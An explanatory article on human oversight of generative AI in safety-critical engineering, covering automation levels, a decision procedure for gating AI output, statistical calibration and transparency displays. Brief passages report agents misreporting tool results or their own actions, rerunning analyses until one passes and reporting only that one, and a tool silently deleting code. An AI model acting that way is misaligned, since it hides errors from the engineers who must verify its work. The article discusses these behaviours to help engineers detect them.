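# Human-in-the-loop design for generative AI in safety-critical engineering

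## What generative AI does in safety-critical engineering, and what the human is there for

Human-in-the-loop design means arranging a partly automatic process so that it waits for a person's decision at chosen points. Safety-critical engineering covers aircraft controls, car brakes, chemical plants and other systems whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. In this field, that person has to be a subject-matter expert, someone qualified in the relevant discipline and able to judge the work without the AI's help. Generative AI, usually a large language model (LLM), produces open-ended output such as text, program code or geometry. Engineers have used automatic tools for decades, but each tool did one job. An LLM can draft nearly every kind of document and program an engineering project needs, and the drafts look finished whether or not they are right.

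### Where engineers use it

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the automotive engineers' association SAE, covers the possible uses of LLMs across the whole engineering lifecycle of safety-critical systems. LLMs first proved useful in software development, and their growing capabilities now make them attractive for almost every other engineering task. Thomas and Wagner expect substantial benefits, but also significant development risk wherever engineers adopt the tools without safeguards.

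*Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle* (Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2025) lists tasks for generative AI in engineering cyber-physical systems (CPSs), which are machines that software controls. In early studies, LLMs have derived requirements from safety standards, proposed system architectures, turned written specifications into formal models, produced test scenarios, written code and updated documentation. The list could be extended to geometry, since many computer-aided design (CAD) packages build a part from a script and a model that writes code can write that script. It could also include a plant's operating plan, which is the sort of structured text that LLMs draft readily.

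Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could do harm, has attracted particular interest because it takes so much skilled labour. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one of the most influential methods, the analyst starts with unacceptable losses and identifies the hazards that could lead to them, then the unsafe control actions behind those hazards (such as a brake command that arrives too late), and finally the safety constraints that rule out those actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that STPA's use is limited by its cost rather than its value, and that an LLM could reduce that cost. It also argues that a tool used to analyse safety-critical systems is itself relevant to safety, so somebody has to analyse the tool as well.

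Engineers in three recent projects divided this work between AI and people in different ways. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) started from descriptions of real systems and compared the hazard analyses, safety goals and functional safety requirements that LLMs produced with those of experienced engineers, which served as the standard.

In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) used LLMs to fill in a failure mode and effects analysis and had people validate the result. The analysis is a table of how each component can fail, what would follow and how the failure would be detected. Badly drawn system diagrams markedly reduced the precision of the output, and the models could not reliably devise new detection measures. The second limit should worry a reviewer more, because a poor diagram is visible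 before the analysis begins, whereas an inadequate detection measure looks like the other entries in the completed table.

Padubrin, Kulzer and Guerocak (2026) went further towards automation in *Multi-Agent LLM Architecture for Systems Engineering Automation*, building a pipeline of AI agents for automotive systems engineering. An AI agent is a generative model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. People supervise from inside the pipeline, and structured outputs let them trace a result from end to end. Initial evaluations suggest that the pipeline saves significant engineering effort, but the saving is worthwhile only if supervisors still catch the errors, which cannot be determined by measuring effort.

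### Before release and during operation

All three projects produce engineering artefacts, such as drawings, programs, calculations or reports, before the system enters service, so a mistake has not yet hurt anybody. A wrong entry in a hazard table still has to get past a reviewer, a simulation, a bench test and perhaps an outside assessor. Catching it at any of these stages causes some delay, but if every check misses it, it goes into every copy of the product. *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes using generative AI in this later checking too. The AI helps specify simulation tests for the scenarios that a hazard analysis has identified, such as a person standing near the machine or a component failing, and human safety experts supervise the work.

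AI that advises on or acts within a running system leaves people much less time to intervene. Any intervention has to fit within the process safety time, which is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. The model itself may be too slow. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) examines LLMs as an aid to runtime verification, in which software checks a system against a formal specification while the system runs. It warns that a query to an LLM can take longer than the time available, so designers would have to fall back on smaller models or on predictions prepared offline. A human operator may also be too slow. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, cites the military analyst Peter W. Singer as saying that the operator of a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds had half a second to override it.

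Having several seconds to intervene doesn't help a person who is not looking. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after repeatedly misclassifying her and continuing to drive. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone, and the car gave no prompt to look up. By contrast, Waymo's cars can request guidance from a remote specialist in situations such as a confusing construction site. The specialist gives a general instruction, and the car steers itself. Neither case involves generative AI, and Brown's comparison is a brief one on a publisher's blog, but designers of any running system must likewise choose whether the system alerts the person or the person must notice problems unaided.

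The two settings overlap. Control code is an artefact when an LLM drafts it and becomes part of the running system once an engineer loads it. Nobody will read that code during an emergency, so people have to check it beforehand.

### How generative AI differs from earlier automation

A conventional code generator follows fixed rules and always produces the same output from the same input, so engineers can examine it thoroughly and then rely on it within known limits. Machine-learning systems before LLMs were harder to explain, but each typically gave its user one thing to check, such as a prediction or a risk score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users of generative AI must evaluate long texts or programs, often with no single correct answer to compare them with. For example, a braking requirement can be worded acceptably in many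 ways, but an equally well-written version may leave out the case of a failed sensor, and only someone who already knows that the case belongs there will notice the omission.

The output also varies from run to run. Zafar (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied STPA to the use of LLMs and gave their nondeterminism as the reason they need careful human oversight. Approval therefore applies only to the output reviewed, not to the tool, because an engineer who has accepted one hazard list has learned little about the next one the same prompt will produce.

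Fluency also makes an LLM's errors harder to notice. Its hallucinations, fabricated or inaccurate statements presented as fact, are written in the same confident prose as everything else. Its drafts also lack the gaps and crossings-out that tend to reveal a tired colleague's mistakes. *Watchdogs and Oracles* concludes that engineers cannot take LLM-generated properties or predictions at face value, because without formal validation a subtle flaw may undermine the guarantee they were meant to support.

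Agents add more steps to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face more intermediate actions than they can meaningfully review, arriving faster than they can read. An agent may call a tool that does not exist, call a real one with the wrong parameters or misreport what the tool returned, and these errors can affect later steps. If an agent enters a load in the wrong unit, sizes a bracket from the resulting stress and writes up the calculation, the report will be internally consistent, and a reviewer who checks only for consistency will pass it. Asking the agent what it did may not help, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

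Engineers can also no longer see how the tool was made. Safety-critical industries normally assured earlier machine learning models from data collection through to testing. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), on LLMs in vehicles, observes that companies deploying an LLM have minimal control over how its developer trained it on web-scale text and tested it. Assurance therefore depends more on which model the company chooses and how it monitors that model in use.

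### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the process waits for a person's decision before continuing, and on the loop when the process runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The human is out of the loop when the process runs without any human input. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields, and the human had a different job in each.

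In aviation and aerospace, the loop was a control loop, in which a controller measures a value, compares it with the target, acts, and measures again. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965, which already divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* notes that flight simulators have put pilots inside such loops since the 1960s to train them in emergency procedures. The human's job in this tradition is to prevent unintended harm.

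Weapons policy gave the human the job of authorising the use of force. *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets but fire only on a human command, those that act under an operator who can override them, and those that need no human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US Department of Defense's directive calls the first kind "semi-autonomous" rather than "human in the loop". US nuclear policy still uses the older phrase. According to DiNapoli, it forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

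Machine-learning researchers treat the human as a teacher. IEEE distinguishes active learning, in which the system queries a person, from interactive learning, a continuous exchange, and from machine teaching, in which an expert controls the training signal. An engineer who reviews AI-generated work is there to prevent harm and authorise the next step, but she may also become a teacher without noticing. If a developer uses her approvals as training data, each time she clicks "accept" just to clear a queue, she also trains the model as if the work were good.

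DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should stop using the phrase "human in the loop". He argues that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance. Brown's account of the Tempe crash supports his argument, perhaps unintentionally. She describes the safety driver as nominally in the loop, although by her own definitions a person who monitors and can override is on it. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. He would replace it with a test of "meaningful human control", applied at several stages of development and use.

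The objection is sound when applied to the label "human in the loop" alone, but it is weaker once engineers name the process and the decision. "The program does not load into the controller until the responsible engineer has approved this version" leaves little to argue about, though it does not guarantee that the engineer has read the program. Human Rights Watch similarly allowed for a gap between label and fact when it classified weapons as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop.

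Brown recommends a human in the loop for high-risk tasks and a human on the loop for lower-risk ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but some high-risk hazards may develop too quickly for any process to wait for a person. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led both the North American Aerospace Defense Command and US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that his forces had to move from "in" to "on" the loop because of the pace of decisions, even though the stakes were very high.

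### What engineering control rests on

Certification in aviation and the car industry rested on human accountability long before LLMs. Bucaioni and colleagues draw three principles from it. The first, human responsibility, requires every engineering decision to be traceable to a responsible person throughout the system's life. The second, independent eyes, requires experts who took no part in the design to verify and validate it. The third, human-first, extends the engineers' duty to ethical, legal and societal concerns. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the first two principles restate what safety engineers already do.

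*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) proposes LLMs as assistants for writing and querying the shared models that describe a system's design, and argues that this would hardly disturb existing certification practices. A named human makes every assertion that enters those models, at a specific stage, and safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings are uncertified, as long as qualified people verify the output within an approved process. The paper expects the certification evidence to improve, because engineers too often reconstruct the reasons for a design at certification review, and an assistant could help them record those reasons as they make each decision.

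The argument holds only if qualified people can verify the output, which is doubtful when an agent produces long, fluent, variable work. Bucaioni and colleagues say engineers should instead regard each automated step as a potential loss of control unless they can formally justify its correctness. That is the better default for safety-critical work. An engineering team can relax it wherever it has a check that is independent of the model and small enough for a person to carry out properly.

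Generative AI makes independent checking harder to ensure. If the same model writes both the control code and its tests from the same misreading of a requirement, the faulty code passes. Two engineers working separately may also share a blind spot if both asked the same LLM to explain the design. Using separate people used to be a fair guarantee of separate judgement, but now their evidence also has to come from separate sources, and the record has to show which source supplied what.

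A responsible engineer also needs the power to refuse the work or stop the process. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to intervene, override the system and disregard its output. In practice, an engineer on a project must be able to reject a late drawing without first proving it wrong, and an engineer in a running plant must be able to act while some process safety time remains. Even with this power, she may let a bad artefact through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

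## Deciding which steps need an expert

Expert attention is scarce, so a project has to decide where to use it. Engineers who must approve every AI output will end up skimming many of them. If they review only the outputs that seem important, an error in another output can carry through much of the later work before anybody notices.

### Levels of automation

The best-known way of dividing work between people and computers is much older than generative AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of remote-controlled submersibles, and how their job changes with the degree of automation. It set out ten levels of automation, which became a standard scale. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One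 level up, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without the person.

A designer can automate some stages of a task more than others, which a single scale of automation doesn't capture. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. A plant's alarm system might gather and analyse readings automatically but leave the choice of response to the operator. They proposed that designers choose the levels by considering first the effects on the person, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong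 action.

The levels have proved more useful for describing systems than for predicting how people will perform with them. Jamieson and Skraaning ran realistic simulator studies of process control for twenty years and found human factors models of little use for predicting performance.

A more basic problem for generative AI is that a level of automation specifies who decides but not what makes an output acceptable. "The computer suggests and the human approves" describes both an engineer who measures every dimension of an AI-drafted bracket and one who glances at the picture. The level also doesn't specify what happens after a rejection, or whether a program could check the output better than a person. And no single level fits all the different tasks that generative AI helps with.

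### Dividing the work into units

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), a preprint from Queen's University Belfast, starts from the work instead of the machine. Engineers divide the project into workflow units, each small enough to have a single rule for the AI's role and for acceptance. They define a unit by its inputs, its output and the conditions its inputs must meet, such as correct units of measurement and agreement with earlier documents. No guarantee holds if the inputs break those conditions.

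The activities engineers name, such as writing a report, are often too large to be single units. Software can compare a report's figures with the calculations they came from, but a person has to judge whether the text is complete and clear. Splitting an activity can leave part of the requirement unchecked. If software checks the figures in a pump-mounting report and an engineer reviews only the wording, perhaps nobody checks that the report covers vibration. Tan therefore requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, and accepts that this evidence will usually rest on judgement.

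Each unit has a record of the requirement, any checkable version of it, the rule for AI participation, the mechanism that applies the rule, and the fallback declared in advance for when an artefact fails. The record also lists the conditions on which the unit's guarantee depends, with the evidence for each: a mathematical proof, test data, a recorded decision by somebody with authority, or engineering evidence such as reviews. Until every condition has adequate evidence, AI is not used in the unit and the existing process continues.

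### The decision procedure

Tan distinguishes five regimes, labelled A to E, and splits C in two. Engineers answer these questions in order for each unit and stop at the first one that determines its regime.

1. Does an established conventional tool already produce this output, with evidence that it works, and would AI add nothing worthwhile? Then keep the tool (D).
2. Is AI unable to contribute anything useful, or do the rules forbid it? Then use no AI (E).
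3. Could AI help, but not produce the finished output, for technical reasons or because the organisation forbids it? Then AI advises and an authorised person does the work (C, assist).
4. May AI produce the output, and do engineers have an approved checkable version of the requirement and a working deterministic check, one that always gives the same verdict on the same artefact? Then let the check decide (A).
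5. Is there an approved checkable version, but only a statistical gate that engineers have calibrated on a recurring set of cases? Then let that gate decide (B).
6. If none of these applies, AI may write a draft, and an authorised person accepts or rejects it (C, adjudicate).

When engineers design a steel bracket to hold a pump, a conventional solver already computes the stresses, so AI doesn't replace it. An engineer chooses between a welded and a cast design, perhaps after reading an AI-written comparison. AI writes the program that builds the bracket's geometry, and software checks the result against the approved dimensions. AI also drafts the list of ways the bracket could fail, but no program can determine whether the list is complete, so an engineer must decide whether to accept it.

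The question about conventional tools comes first because an LLM can attempt almost any task, including those that older software does better. For example, comparing a computed stress with its limit takes one line of ordinary code, and checking an AI's answer would mean running that line anyway. The human factors standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a similar rule for automation in general: a function should be automated only if this improves system performance without reducing the person's involvement or awareness. Drawing on the study of policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) also recommends that agencies choose a narrow tool wherever one is viable and document the reasons when it is not.

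Engineers may assign a gate only if it exists and they have evidence that it works. If a deterministic check is possible but nobody has written it, the unit goes to human acceptance for now, and the record lists the gate as a target. This prevents teams from relying on a planned check to justify current AI output.

### What each regime guarantees

| Regime | How an output gets accepted | What the regime guarantees | What it leaves open |
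|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterministic gate | It passes a deterministic check | Every admitted artefact satisfies the checkable version, if the check is sound | Whether the checkable version captures the requirement |
| B: statistical gate | It scores above a calibrated threshold | At a stated confidence, the error rate among admitted artefacts stays within a limit and the gate admits a minimum share | Whether any particular artefact is right |
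| C, assist: human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person produces it | A named person made the decision, and the record labels all AI material as advice | Whether the decision is right |
| C, adjudicate: human acceptance of an AI draft | An authorised person accepts the draft | No draft goes out without that person's recorded acceptance | Whether the draft is right |
| D: retained conventional tool | The tool produces it within its validated range | No AI output replaces the tool's output | Whether the engineering model suits the question |
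| E: no AI | The existing non-AI process produces it | No AI artefact contributed | The quality of that work |

The deterministic gate's guarantee doesn't depend on how good the AI is. If the check is sound, meaning that it accepts an artefact only when the artefact satisfies the checkable version, a poor model only causes more rejections. The check may also reject good work, which wastes time but doesn't reduce safety. Few engineering checks come with a mathematical proof of soundness, so teams usually rely on tests, code review and a separately written second version of the check for evidence.

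When a human accepts an artefact, the record shows that an authorised engineer took responsibility for it, and an auditor can find out who and why. The record gives no probability that the artefact is correct, so acceptance guarantees much less than people tend to assume. Tan leaves open whether AI advice makes experts' decisions better or worse, because only experiments can settle that.

Keeping a conventional solver doesn't guarantee a correct result. It can solve its equations accurately on a mesh too coarse to show the peak stress. Choosing the mesh and deciding how the model represents the supports should therefore be treated as separate steps from running the solver, and they usually need an engineer.

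The regimes are hard to rank by safety because they offer different kinds of guarantee. For example, a deterministic gate may prove that a bolt hole has the right diameter, while an engineer judges whether the bracket should have bolts. In Tan's own trial on an aircraft wing spar, only one of 17 units went to a deterministic gate, ten involved human judgement or acceptance, and six kept conventional tools.

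### How many cases a statistical gate needs

Some outputs can be checked in full, but doing so every time would take too much work. Tan gives the hypothetical example of AI-written summaries of standard inspection records, where only an engineer can confirm some of the entries. Software scores each summary using quick checks, such as consistency tests, and accepts those that score above a threshold. Engineers calibrate this process by checking a sample of summaries in full.

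The simplest case shows how large that sample must be. Suppose the engineers fix the gate beforehand, collect k artefacts that it admitted, and find no errors in any of them. They want to claim that the true error rate among admitted artefacts is at most α. If the rate were exactly α and the cases independent, the chance of k correct artefacts in a row would be (1 − α)ᵏ, and it would be smaller still at any higher rate. The claim holds at confidence 1 − δ once that chance is no greater than δ:

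(1 − α)ᵏ ≤ δ, and therefore k ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

When α is small, −ln(1 − α) is close to α, so k ≈ ln(1/δ)/α. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the engineers need roughly 3/α admitted cases, where α is the error rate they want to claim. The exact formula gives 299 cases for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

These are minimum figures. If the gate admits 60% of what the AI produces, the engineers need about 500 artefacts to get 299 admitted ones. A plan that tolerates one error in the sample needs 473 admitted artefacts instead of 299. If the engineers choose the threshold by looking at the same sample, the simple formula no longer applies. They also need a bound on the share of artefacts the gate admits, because a gate that rejects everything makes no errors but is useless.

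Each case in the sample needs a trustworthy verdict, usually from an expert. At ten minutes each, 2,995 verdicts take about 500 hours, and the team has to recalibrate after any material change to the model or the kind of work. Demonstrating an error rate below one in a million would take about three million cases without an error. A statistical gate without later checks will therefore rarely be enough for a fault that could kill somebody.

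The method does not work for one-off designs, because the formula describes repeated draws from a population and a new wing or reactor vessel is a single case. A team could pool the new design with 299 earlier brackets, but the result would apply to it only if it were a typical member of that group, and designs usually get special attention because they are atypical. Tan declines to use subjective probabilities instead. Counting votes from several models would not solve the problem either, because their errors are substantially correlated, as Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Tan cites, found across more than 350 language models.

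### The gap between a requirement and its checkable version

Both gates test an artefact against criteria that a computer or a reference procedure can evaluate, and these are rarely the requirement itself. For example, the requirement might be that a bracket carries the pump in all operating conditions without permanent deformation, while the check might be that computed stress stays below the yield strength under three specified loads. Someone chose those loads, and a geometry that passes the check may still bend permanently under a load they left out.

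The checkable version of a requirement may misstate it because the original text was ambiguous, somebody copied a threshold wrongly, or nobody wrote down a convention that everyone in the trade knows. The program may also misapply the checkable version, for example by testing the average stress when the rule concerns the maximum. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program implements a rule correctly, but they generally cannot prove that the rule captures a requirement written in ordinary language, even if a manager has approved it. In the wing-spar study, the approved stress rule allowed for a misleading peak where the spar was clamped but not for another where the load was applied.

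Tan proposes making the translation a separate workflow unit. An LLM may draft the checkable version, but an authorised engineer accepts it, helped by small automatic checks, such as whether every threshold matches the cited table. Any later change produces a new version, and the team re-evaluates every gate that depends on it. Expert time is more useful here than almost anywhere else, because a mistake in the rule affects every artefact the gate admits afterwards.

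The gap also enters into any claim that a gated AI does better than the process it replaces. For recurring work, Tan derives a lower bound on the gain in the share of outputs that meet the requirement:

gain ≥ a × (q − η − γ)

Here a is the share of cases the gate admits, q is the existing process's error rate on those same cases, η is the share of admitted artefacts that fail the checkable version of the requirement, and γ is the share that satisfy it but fail the real requirement. The bound assumes that the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the old process would have. Suppose the gate admits 60% of cases, engineers used to get 2% of those wrong, η is 1% and γ is 0.5%. The gain is then at least 0.3 percentage points. But if the gate admits mostly easy cases, on which the engineers erred only 1% of the time, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. A team that compares the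 gate with its engineers' overall error rate will in that case overstate the gate's benefit.

### Grounds for a stricter rule

Tan's procedure has no separate question about how severe an error would be. Severity can affect whether an organisation lets AI produce the finished output, which the procedure does cover, but it should be considered explicitly, along with reversibility and the time available.

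Severity is the harm that follows if an error gets past every later check. It is hard to judge because engineers may not know where an output will end up. Relins and Birks describe a police incident summary that looks like clerical help until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about somebody's safety. An AI summary of maintenance logs could likewise affect safety if a planner uses it to lengthen the interval between inspections. Engineers should therefore rate a unit by the most serious decision that can draw on its output, and rate it again when somebody finds a new use for it.

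Relins and Birks go further and suggest treating all policing as high-stakes, to avoid endless argument about the threshold. Doing the same for a whole engineering project would bring back uniform review, in which a parts list gets as much attention as a brake controller. Their warning about cumulative effects is more useful. Many minor AI outputs can together shape what an organisation believes about its equipment, even if no single output would justify an expert's time.

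Decisions become harder to reverse as the work proceeds. An engineer can easily withdraw a drawing until the foundry has cast the part. The stricter rule should apply just before any step that nobody can undo, such as loading software into a controller, ordering tooling or opening a relief valve.

If the process safety time is too short for a person to decide, an approval step offers no protection. The stricter choice is to leave the action to a conventional protective system and keep the AI out of it.

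A team can make a rule stricter without adding human review. For a deterministic gate, it can widen the set of checks or require better evidence of soundness, and for a statistical gate, it can lower the permitted error rate. It can also require an engineer to accept each artefact that passes an automatic gate, or use AI only for advice and not to produce the output.

### Does full review cancel the saving?

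In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI cannot deliver both the savings of automation and the safety of full human review. A person reviewing an older system's risk score only had to decide whether the score made sense in a wider context, but general-purpose AI produces the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, the reviewer must either already know the right analysis, which makes the AI's version redundant, or work it out independently, which means doing the work again.

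The argument assumes that checking an artefact takes about as long as making it, which is untrue of some artefacts. Routing a pipe through a crowded machinery room may take days of trial and error, while software can confirm in seconds that the finished route touches nothing. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to draft such an artefact herself and one hour to deal with an AI version and its automatic check. If 70% of the AI's attempts pass and she does the rest by hand, she spends an average of 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 hours on each artefact. If she needs seven hours to review each attempt, the average rises to 9.4 hours, which is longer than drafting every artefact by hand.

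Software developers already rely heavily on automated checks. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined fifty specifications, taken from a public catalogue, for letting coding agents work unattended. Thirty-five relied mainly on deterministic tests or fixed rules, eleven on another model's opinion, and one on a human checkpoint. Macedo concludes that the hard part is designing the check rather than writing the prompt, and that an agent has no reproducible point at which to stop if its goal is purely a matter of judgement. Macedo did not run the specifications, so the count shows which checks developers prefer but does not measure how many errors got through.

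The reply to Relins and Birks fails wherever the quick check covers only part of what matters. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who gave AI models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. If an engineer has to read all the code to find the remaining faults, the tests have saved her little work. The reply is stronger for a pipe's clearance, because engineers can list most of the requirements.

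Reviewing AI output saves little time when the worst errors are omissions. A reviewer can quickly confirm each line of an AI-drafted hazard list, but to find what is missing, they have to do the hazard analysis themselves. The same is largely true of choosing a design concept and judging whether an odd test result matters. Relins and Birks are right about such tasks, and a project plan can expect a large saving on them only if the review is weak.

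The reply can also fail because the check takes too long to build. In the example above, each artefact saves 4.6 hours, so a check that takes 90 hours to write, validate and approve saves time overall only from about the twentieth artefact. For a one-off design, the check takes more time than it saves unless the team can reuse it. Tan had no comparable manual baseline for the wing spar and doesn't claim to have saved time or money.

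AI may still be worth using where it saves no time. An engineer can write her own hazard list and then compare it with the AI's. This takes longer than working alone, but the comparison may reveal a hazard she forgot, such as a failed sensor. Writing her list first also lets her think the problem through before the AI's fluent version can influence her.

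## Showing engineers what the AI did and on what basis

An engineer who has to accept or reject an AI-made artefact needs to know where its numbers came from, what the AI assumed and which attempts it discarded. A finished drawing or page of figures doesn't show this. Aron Lindberg, a professor of information systems quoted in IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*, argues that people who validate an output need tools for inspecting the work process, so that they can judge for themselves how the result came about.

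### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Human factors researchers studied this problem long before LLMs. In 1995 Mica Endsley described situation awareness as a person's knowledge of the state of a changing environment, and divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A plant operator may see that the pressure in a tank is rising without understanding that a blocked outlet is causing it. Or she may understand the cause but not realise that the pressure will reach its limit in four minutes.

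Endsley's theory concerns what the person knows. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses it to work out what a machine's display should contain. Its model also has three levels. The first covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and the third covers its predictions, including the chance of failure and any uncertainty. Unlike Endsley's levels, these don't build on one another, so an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

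The model is meant to match people's trust to the agent's reliability, which sometimes means lowering that trust. Chen and colleagues expected a good display to make operators trust an unreliable agent less, and they counted both justified acceptances and justified refusals as successes. They also warned that more information gives operators more to read, which may increase their workload.

### What the experiments found

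In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed several uncrewed vehicles through simulated missions. For each mission an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the participant decided which to use. Every participant used three displays: one with the basic plan, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

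*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments based on the model, reports that participants decided most accurately with the fullest display. They were better at accepting the agent's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, with no increase in response time or reported workload. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface, the fullest display again led to the best decisions without extra workload, but participants took significantly longer to respond. A few extra seconds hardly matter when an engineer is reviewing a drawing, but in a running plant they use up part of the process safety time.

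Another experiment in the review used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. Adding predictions to the display helped them understand the reasons for the robot's actions and anticipate its next state, although the choice of display explained only about 6% of the variation in their understanding. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Perhaps that information is more useful for choosing between plans than for following a machine's progress.

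These results support the model for simulated vehicle tasks, but the participants in the planning studies were college students, not trained operators. The model also does not ensure that the reasons shown on the screen are the actual basis for the agent's output. In the planning studies, researchers built both the simulated agent and its displays. An LLM generates its stated reasons the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they may not reflect how it produced its answer.

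### What an engineering reviewer should see, and when

For AI-made engineering work, the three levels translate into a longer list of items, which an expert needs at different times.

| When | What the expert sees | What she can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI starts | The task exactly as the model will receive it, and the source documents with their revision numbers | A missing requirement or an outdated drawing |
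| While it works | New assumptions, and tool calls that failed or that the AI repeated | A wrong turn, before later results depend on it |
| When it submits an artefact | Inputs with units and sources, tool calls with raw results, changes since the last accepted version, failed and skipped checks, uncertainty | A wrong input, an unrequested change or a result chosen from several |
| Before it acts on files or equipment | The exact action, what it will affect, the expected result and whether anybody can undo it | A consequence that the model had no information about |

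Discarded results matter because an agent can try again until something passes. Suppose it runs a stress analysis six times with different meshes, and only the sixth run meets the limit. The report will contain only the sixth result, but a reviewer who can see all six will ask whether the last mesh was better or just coarser.

Changes should have their own entry because an LLM asked to correct one paragraph or function may alter others. Two of the chip engineers interviewed by Intel's researchers had seen a tool remove functions from their code. Ordinary software can show such edits by comparing the new version with the last accepted one, so engineers don't have to rely on the AI to report them.

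### Controlling the model's context

An engineer knows what she typed, but the model receives much more. The tool's developer may add hidden instructions, earlier parts of the conversation may carry over, and a search program may insert passages from company documents. All of this is the model's context, and any of it can change the answer.

In *Controlling Context*, Intel researchers Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten hardware and seven software engineers about the in-house chatbots they used for chip design. They selected heavy users, whose use of the tools had generated more than 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) in 30 days. The researchers expected accuracy to be the main concern, but other problems outweighed it in every interview. Chip designers already spend more than half of their development effort on verification, and they relied on it to catch faulty code whether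 a colleague or a chatbot had written it.

The most common problem, which eleven engineers reported, was how the tools handled documents. A chatbot would answer with the contents of a neighbouring table cell, or draw on a footnote instead of the more authoritative main text. Nine engineers said answers were too generic to use, and six reported failures in numerical work such as converting between number formats. Moss and colleagues attribute most of these problems to a mismatch of context, for example when a tool ignored the version of a programming language or the company's vocabulary.

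The engineers tried to supply the missing context, but they were largely guessing. One concluded from the chatbot's answers that it remembered the instructions in the first prompt, and stopped repeating them. Others broke the work into small functions that they could test one at a time. Hidden instructions made the guessing harder. For example, if a developer has told the model to write for a young reader, an engineer who wants a technical explanation may rephrase her request many times without learning why it fails.

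Moss and colleagues recommend showing users the tool's hidden instructions, what it carries over between exchanges, and how uncertain it is about the request and its answer. They also suggest letting a small team restrict which documents the model can use. In safety-critical work, that would let an engineer exclude a withdrawn standard before it could affect a calculation.

The study covers seventeen enthusiastic users at one company, and it counts kinds of complaint rather than errors. The engineers were also calm about accuracy because they could verify the tools' output in ways that many kinds of engineering work lack. A test bench, for example, won't reveal a hazard missing from a list. Even in chip design, eight of the seventeen doubted that a novice would recognise the tools' mistakes.

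### A record for one calculation

A provenance record documents the inputs, model version, tool calls, checks and people behind an artefact. The hypothetical record below covers one calculation, the bending stress in a steel plate that holds a pump out from a wall. The stress is the bending moment divided by the section modulus, a measure of how well the plate's cross-section resists bending.

| Field | Entry |
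|---|---|
| Artefact | Bending stress in the bracket plate, version 3 |
| Task as received | File 1: full text sent to the model, including the developer's instructions and retrieved passages |
| Model | Name, exact version, settings, date and time |
| Inputs and sources | Pump mass 110 kg (data sheet, revision C, page 2, "dry mass"); distance from wall 250 mm and plate section 6 × 60 mm (drawing, revision B); yield strength 235 MPa (material certificate) |
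| Assumptions | Load doubled to allow for start-up and vibration; wall fixing rigid; bending only |
| Tool call | File 2: calculation script, version 1.4, with the values passed to it |
| Raw result | File 3: moment 539.6 N·m; section modulus 3,600 mm³; stress 149.9 MPa |
| Checks | Units consistent: pass. Stress below 156.7 MPa (yield strength ÷ 1.5): pass. Independent calculation: not done |
| Change since version 2 | Plate thinned from 8 mm to 6 mm; stress up from 112.4 MPa |
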